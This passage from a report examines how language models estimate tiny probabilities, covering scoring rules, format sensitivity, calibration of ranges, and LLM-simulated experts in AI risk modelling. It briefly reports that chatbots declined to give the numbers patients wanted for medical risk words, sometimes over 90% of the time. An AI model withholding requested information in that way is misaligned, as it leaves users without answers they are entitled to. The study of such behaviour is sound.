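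Some of the small differences were probably due to chance. In the main experiment, the model trained on the Brier score had a slightly better Brier score than the one trained on the log score. When the researchers repeated both versions with three random seeds, the log-trained models had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the ranking scores were equal.

The models differed more consistently in the type of error they made. The researchers used a statistical model to divide forecasting error into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and a lack of useful information. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. Less noise might make a model's answers steadier from run to run, but the results don't show whether those answers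 would agree better across formats, because every prompt asked for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and gave 0.75 as an example.

The experiment also provides little evidence about tiny probabilities. Before calculating rewards, the researchers limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Forecasts of 0.1%, 0.01% and 1 in a billion therefore earned the same reward, so training did not reward the model for distinguishing between them. The limits also kept the worst possible log score at about −6.9, above the −8 the model received for an unreadable answer.

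Removing the limit would help only a little. When an event doesn't happen, saying 0.01% instead of 0.1% improves the log score by 0.0009, while saying 30% instead of 40% improves it by 0.15, about 170 times as much. The same change from 0.1% to 0.01% improves the Brier score by about 0.000001. A model trained on ordinary news questions therefore learns mostly about probabilities in the middle of the range. To train it on very small probabilities, researchers would need many rare events with accurate records, or events whose probabilities they already know.

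### Scoring against a known probability

In simulated worlds like those described earlier, researchers can score a forecast against an event's probability instead of its outcome. Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss for this situation. It uses the general formula above with the weight:

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

The parameter α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The researchers multiply each loss by q^(α−2), where q is the true probability, to average over events of different rarity. The weighted loss depends almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error counts about the same at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in a million.

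The table shows the loss for a hundredfold error, with ε close to zero.

| α | 100 times too high | 100 times too low | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,900 | 0.49 | Squared error |
| 1 | 94.4 | 3.6 | Log score, near zero |
| 1.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 | None |
| 2 | 3.6 | 94.4 | Itakura–Saito loss |

This explains the result for the accident. The Brier and log scores correspond to α = 0 and α = 1, and any rule with α below 1.5 penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. At α = 2, the log score's penalties for overestimates and underestimates are swapped.

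The loss for an estimate of zero depends on ε. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to 1% of the smallest true probability in the test divided by the largest error factor of interest. If the smallest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the largest factor is 100, ε is one in 100 million. With α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for that event has a loss of about 196, 12 times the loss for a hundredfold error. An optional setting gives extra weight to the rarest events.

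Changing α can change which method scores best. The researchers compared ways of estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular token, at true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With α = 1.5, a method whose estimates were scattered around the truth was best for two of the three models and tied for best for the third. With α = 2, a method that systematically overestimated did better, because it avoided the errors that the loss penalizes most. Anyone using the loss should therefore choose α before seeing the results. The loss has not yet been tested on stated probabilities of real-world events.

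A simpler alternative is to square the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true probability. This penalises hundredfold overestimates and underestimates equally, but it isn't a proper rule and is undefined at zero. If a model gives equal weight to the five estimates in the earlier example, from 0.0001% to 1%, its overall probability is 0.22%, but an answer of 0.01% minimises the squared logarithmic error. Under the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, the best answer is 0.22% for any α and ε, provided that they and the weight given to the event are fixed in advance.

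### Which score to use

The log score is usually better than the Brier score for rare events with reliable records, because it distinguishes much more clearly between small probabilities. Serafini and colleagues suggest it may also suit alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths. But a few wrong records can dominate the result, so researchers should check the record of any event reported to have happened after a forecast near zero.

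The Brier score penalizes such errors less and works well for questions with a substantial chance of either outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside calibration and the log score. Where the true probability is known, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss lets evaluators state explicitly how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

### Whether a score rewards agreement across formats

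A proper scoring rule indirectly rewards a model for giving consistent answers across formats. If the model assigns a single probability to an accident, its best answer in every format is the one that converts to that probability. This holds as long as the researcher converts every answer to a probability before scoring it.

Scoring rules give a model an incentive to correct its probabilities only in the formats that are scored. A model trained only on percentages gets no feedback on its odds or logarithms, and improvements in one format may not carry over to the others. Even if every format is scored, the reward for correcting a tiny probability is small, and a cap can eliminate it.

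A proper score also rewards a model for reporting what it believes at the time. If two formats lead the model to reason differently, it may form different beliefs about the same accident, and its honest reports of them would be inconsistent. Over enough questions, the format that led to less accurate beliefs would get a worse average score, but for very rare events that could take tens of thousands of outcomes.

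Researchers could reward agreement directly by asking the same question in several formats, scoring each answer with a proper scoring rule, and subtracting a penalty for the gap between the answers' logarithms. The penalty wouldn't discourage honesty, because a model with one belief could avoid it by reporting that belief in every format. The scoring rule would still be necessary, because a model could also avoid the penalty by answering 1% to every question. No published experiment appears to have trained a model this way.

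## What format sensitivity means for using a model's risk estimate

Suppose a company asks a model for the yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion. If it asks for a percentage, the model gives 0.5%, which implies an expected loss of $50 million a year. If it asks for the "1 in X" format, the model gives 1 in 100,000, which implies an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A safeguard that would prevent the accident costs $5 million a year, which is worth paying only under the first estimate.

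If a company cares only about expected losses, a safeguard that removes a risk entirely is worth buying when the probability is above a break-even value:

break-even probability = cost of the safeguard / size of the loss

The break-even probability here is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which lies between the model's two answers. If the safeguard cost $50,000, both answers would support buying it, and if it cost $100 million, neither would. So the format affects this decision only when the answers fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. Averaging the answers doesn't settle the decision, because the arithmetic mean implies an expected loss of $25 million and the geometric mean implies $2.2 million.

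The same problem arises when a regulator sets a limit on risk. US aviation guidance requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a threshold that quantified risks make possible. An estimate that changes 500-fold with the format can't show whether a system meets such a limit.

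Much smaller format effects can also matter. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. That fivefold rise is smaller than the typical tenfold gap between two question formats in the older lethality experiment. If a model gave one estimate as a percentage and the other as odds, the change in format could hide the effect of the new capabilities. If both estimates use the same format, their ratio may be informative even when the estimates themselves are wrong.

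### Three explanations for a format-sensitive answer

The model may have a fairly stable belief about a risk, which each format distorts. Models' estimates respond sensibly to information, which supports this view. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked models to predict how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 knew which agents and tasks were involved, their predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Without that information, the correlations were weak or negative. Estimates that reflected no underlying belief wouldn't improve this way. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of models' revisions varied with how researchers asked, but that the revisions followed a similar pattern on a logarithmic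 scale.

If this explanation is right, a new piece of evidence should multiply the model's odds by about the same factor in every format. The gap between two formats should also be similar for similar events, so a user could estimate it from events whose risks are known and correct for it.

A second explanation is that the model has no particular estimate before it is prompted. What it has learned about reactors may be compatible with both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the format then helps determine which it writes. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of models how many criminal groups would attempt a type of ransomware attack if the groups had a highly capable AI. The baseline without AI was 10 groups. The median answer was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1, yet both panels cited similar limits, such as law enforcement and market saturation. This example compares two models rather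 than two formats, but it shows that similar arguments can accompany very different estimates.

On this view, a model's estimates in different formats should differ little for events with familiar statistics and unpredictably for speculative ones. The same evidence might also change the odds by different factors depending on the format. A correction fitted to one set of risks would then fail on another.

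The third explanation is a mistake that a calculation would fix, such as a misplaced decimal point or a figure that answers a slightly different question. Lorenz and Fritz traced one large disagreement to the second kind. Human experts had estimated the average ransom that attackers would receive. Their worksheet listed the share of victims who pay as 30% and the average payment as $550,000, and the experts started from $550,000. When panels of models did the same task, four of the five members in each panel started from about $165,000, which is the average over all victims (30% of $550,000). Once the researchers specified that they meant the average among victims who pay, every panel member's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

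The conversion task described earlier would reveal arithmetic mistakes, and rewording the question should remove a misunderstanding. This explanation probably accounts for few of the large gaps, but it is the easiest to check, so it makes sense to rule it out first. For risks like human extinction, the second explanation seems the most plausible, because there is so little evidence to pin down a number. Nobody appears to have run the tests that would distinguish the three explanations.

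### When "rare" means 4%

A probability can change when it moves between formats, as can happen on drug labels. The European Commission recommends fixed meanings for the words that describe how common a side effect is. A "rare" side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "very rare" one up to 1 in 10,000, so a 1-in-20,000 side effect is very rare.

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpret such words when patients ask about them. The table compares the official upper limits with the models' averages, as reported by Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work.

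| Word | Official upper limit | Models' average upper limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 36% | 3.6 |
| Uncommon | 1% | 12% | 12 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 4% | 40 |

The ratio of the models' limit to the official one grows as events become rarer, because each step down the scale lowers the official limit tenfold but the models' limit only threefold. Extrapolating this pattern would put the upper limit for "very rare" at about 1.3%, or 130 times the official limit.

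People make the same kind of error. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the public's average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. The models' 4% may be somewhat closer to the official meaning, although the studies asked in different ways. In 10 of the 12 samples asked about preferences, most participants wanted numbers, alone or with words. The chatbots often didn't provide them, especially when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* reports that they declined more than 90% of the time in some instances.

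All four models are old, and newer ones may match the official definitions better. A user can avoid the problem by giving the model the label's number or definition instead of the word. Asking the same model twice is a poor check, because Petridis and colleagues found that a model's consistency in using such words was only loosely related to how well its numbers matched people's.

### How much to trust a model's own range

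Models are not yet good at giving ranges that reveal the uncertainty a single number hides. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave models 100 sample predictions for an event and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. Most models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the predictions varied. A different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's certainty score to 0.57. The lowest typical probability in the test was 5%, so it provides little evidence about rare events.

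The ranges that models give around their estimates can also be unreliable. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models gave an estimate and a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More capable models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

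The models in Lorenz and Fritz's study did better, with ranges that contained the true success rate in 39% to 80% of cases. Those models could see the results of similar agents, and the researchers asked them for plausible ranges without specifying 95%.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how wide a range should be. For questions with known answers, they divided the model's error by the width of its range. They then found a value q that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and used it to build new ranges:

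corrected range = estimate ± q × width of the original range

This brought most of the ranges close to 95% coverage. The value of q was typically between 2 and 5, which the researchers describe as widening the ranges two to five times. By their formula, which adds q widths on each side, the new ranges are 4 to 10 times as wide.

The formula, which adds and subtracts q times the width of the range from the estimate, needs changing for tiny probabilities. Suppose a model estimates 0.1%, with a range from 0.05% to 0.2%. If q is 2, the corrected range runs from −0.2% to 0.4%, but a probability can't be negative. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of these probabilities, with q still at 2, gives a range from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 63. Both ends are now possible, but fitting q properly would require rare events with known probabilities.

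The models' errors don't always go in the same direction either. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. In the simulated cities described earlier, models overestimated rare disasters. A user who halves every estimate because they assume models exaggerate would make the health answers worse.

### Language models in place of experts

Researchers have begun using language models to supply the numbers in risk assessments, because few people are experts in both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using simulated experts to replace or supplement human ones. The workshop report recommends a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise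 their estimates.

The method developed by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, mostly avoids asking for tiny probabilities. It calculates the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the success rates for steps such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. For each step, the model receives the success rate without AI and estimates the rate with it. It gives a best estimate, a minimum, a maximum and its confidence in that range. The prompt includes advice against using only round increments and an instruction to check the estimate against the baseline, both as a ratio and as a difference in percentage points.

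The answer template is "Final probability: 0.XX", so if the model follows it literally, its smallest possible answer above zero is 1%. This hardly matters for the steps in the study's main ransomware example, whose most likely baseline values run from 30% to 100%. Multiplying those values gives a chance of about 2% that an attempt completes every step. But if a step had a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the model would have to either overstate it tenfold or enter zero, and a zero would make the estimated chance of the whole attack zero too.

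Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of attack. Nine human experts made estimates for one type, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, made them for all nine. On the type both assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

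The gaps between the human experts' and the model's estimates of each factor grew when the factors were multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower. In some cases in the study, the experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were more than ten times the model's. The model also expressed less uncertainty than the experts, and sometimes estimated a lower risk from a more capable AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately because their method probably understates them.

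Experts simulated by one model are also less independent than they look. When Lorenz and Fritz had models repeat this exercise, changing the simulated expert moved the first estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 4.8. After the panel members saw a summary of each other's answers, the effect of changing the expert fell to 0.5 points, but the effect of changing the model fell only to 4.4. Five experts simulated by one model may therefore agree because they share its tendencies, including those with particular formats, so answers from different models provide a better check.

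None of these studies seems to have collected the same estimate in several formats. Doing so would be cheap, since Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on the 3,715 model calls for their main experiments with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### What a user can do

One approach is to rely on the order of a model's estimates and ignore their size. People's rankings stayed fairly consistent when the format changed, though one model's rankings of its own confidence did not. In one exercise in Lorenz and Fritz's study, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated higher risks than the human experts but ranked the five scenarios in the same order. A ranking could help a safety team decide which of several similar hazards to investigate first.

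A ranking can't show whether any of the hazards justifies spending money, and it can mislead when the losses differ. Suppose one accident has a 1% chance of costing $10 million and another has a 1-in-20,000 chance of costing $1 billion. The expected losses are $100,000 and $50,000, so the first deserves more attention. A model that halves all log-odds, as in the earlier example, would keep the probabilities in the right order but give them as 9.1% and 0.70%. The expected losses would then be about $0.9 million and $7 million, making the second accident look far worse.

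Another remedy is to collect answers in several formats, in separate conversations, and report the lowest and highest. If both are on the same side of the break-even probability, the format doesn't affect the decision. The user should choose the formats in advance, because each extra one can only widen the range. Even a narrow range may be wrong, since the formats can share an error.

The answers should stay separate because a shared discussion can produce agreement for bad reasons. In the ransom task, one member of the Claude Opus 4.1 panel correctly started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After seeing the others' much lower answers, it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000.

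Requiring the model to give a base rate and show its calculation should do more to remove the format effect. Suppose records show one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the model argues that a new design halves the risk. The estimate is then 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year, and the format has little influence because the model or a calculator can simply convert that figure to 0.0025% or a base-10 logarithm of −4.60. A critic can also challenge the choice of records or the halving. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, argues similarly for breaking a risk into explicit parts, because a final figure alone doesn't show where experts disagree.

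The calculation must include the numbers the model actually used. In the ransom task, Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations never mentioned the starting figure of $165,000, which appeared only in its reasoning traces. A user should therefore ask for every input and repeat the arithmetic independently. This does not solve the problem for risks with no obvious base rate, such as human extinction, because the format could influence the inputs as easily as it influences a direct answer.

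### Imprecise probabilities

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, often an interval, used when the evidence doesn't justify a single one. For the $10 billion accident, the interval might run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. The available evidence doesn't favour any one probability in that interval, whereas a 95% range for a statistic such as the number of smokers describes a known quantity with some error.

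Asking for an interval suits the second explanation above, in which the model has no single number to report. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that ordinary probabilities don't always capture how models behave, particularly when questions are ambiguous. They propose prompts that ask separately about uncertainty over which answer is right and uncertainty over the probabilities themselves, and they report that this makes models' statements of uncertainty more faithful. However, the model must still write the ends of the interval in some format, so they could shift just as a single estimate does.

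*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that vague words can be an advantage when no precise probability is available, because numbers can suggest more precision than the speaker has. The medical results are a reason to prefer a numerical interval, which shows uncertainty without making the reader guess what "rare" means. A coarser option is to report only the order of magnitude, as in one of the risk-assessment methods that Murray, Barrett and colleagues reviewed. They chose not to use imprecise probabilities in their own method because the calculations can be demanding.

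Many people will object that such a range is useless, whereas a single figure at least allows a company to act. A manager who learns that the expected loss is somewhere between $100,000 and $50 million could use the range to justify either spending $5 million or not spending it.

But a single figure would hide the uncertainty. The manager who receives 0.5% would buy the safeguard without knowing that the same model's estimate in another format would have supported not buying it. The format would then have determined the decision, probably without anyone noticing.

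The manager can also use the range to estimate how much to pay for better evidence. Suppose the manager thinks the two answers are equally likely to be right. The expected loss is then about $25 million, so the company should buy the $5 million safeguard. If a study could first establish which answer was right, the company would buy the safeguard only in the high-risk case and accept an expected loss of $100,000 in the other. Its average cost would fall from $5 million to $2.55 million, so the study would be worth up to $2.45 million, but a manager who had seen only one answer would have no reason to commission it.

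The objection is stronger when no study is possible before the deadline. The company then needs a rule for choosing within the range, preferably one it adopted before seeing the numbers. A cautious rule is to act on the highest probability, which would justify spending up to $50 million on this safeguard. That may be sensible for an irreversible catastrophe, but it makes the decision depend heavily on whichever format gives the highest answer. If the company instead weights the answers equally, as in the example, it is back to a single probability of about 0.25%, though it can now see how much that figure depends on the weights.
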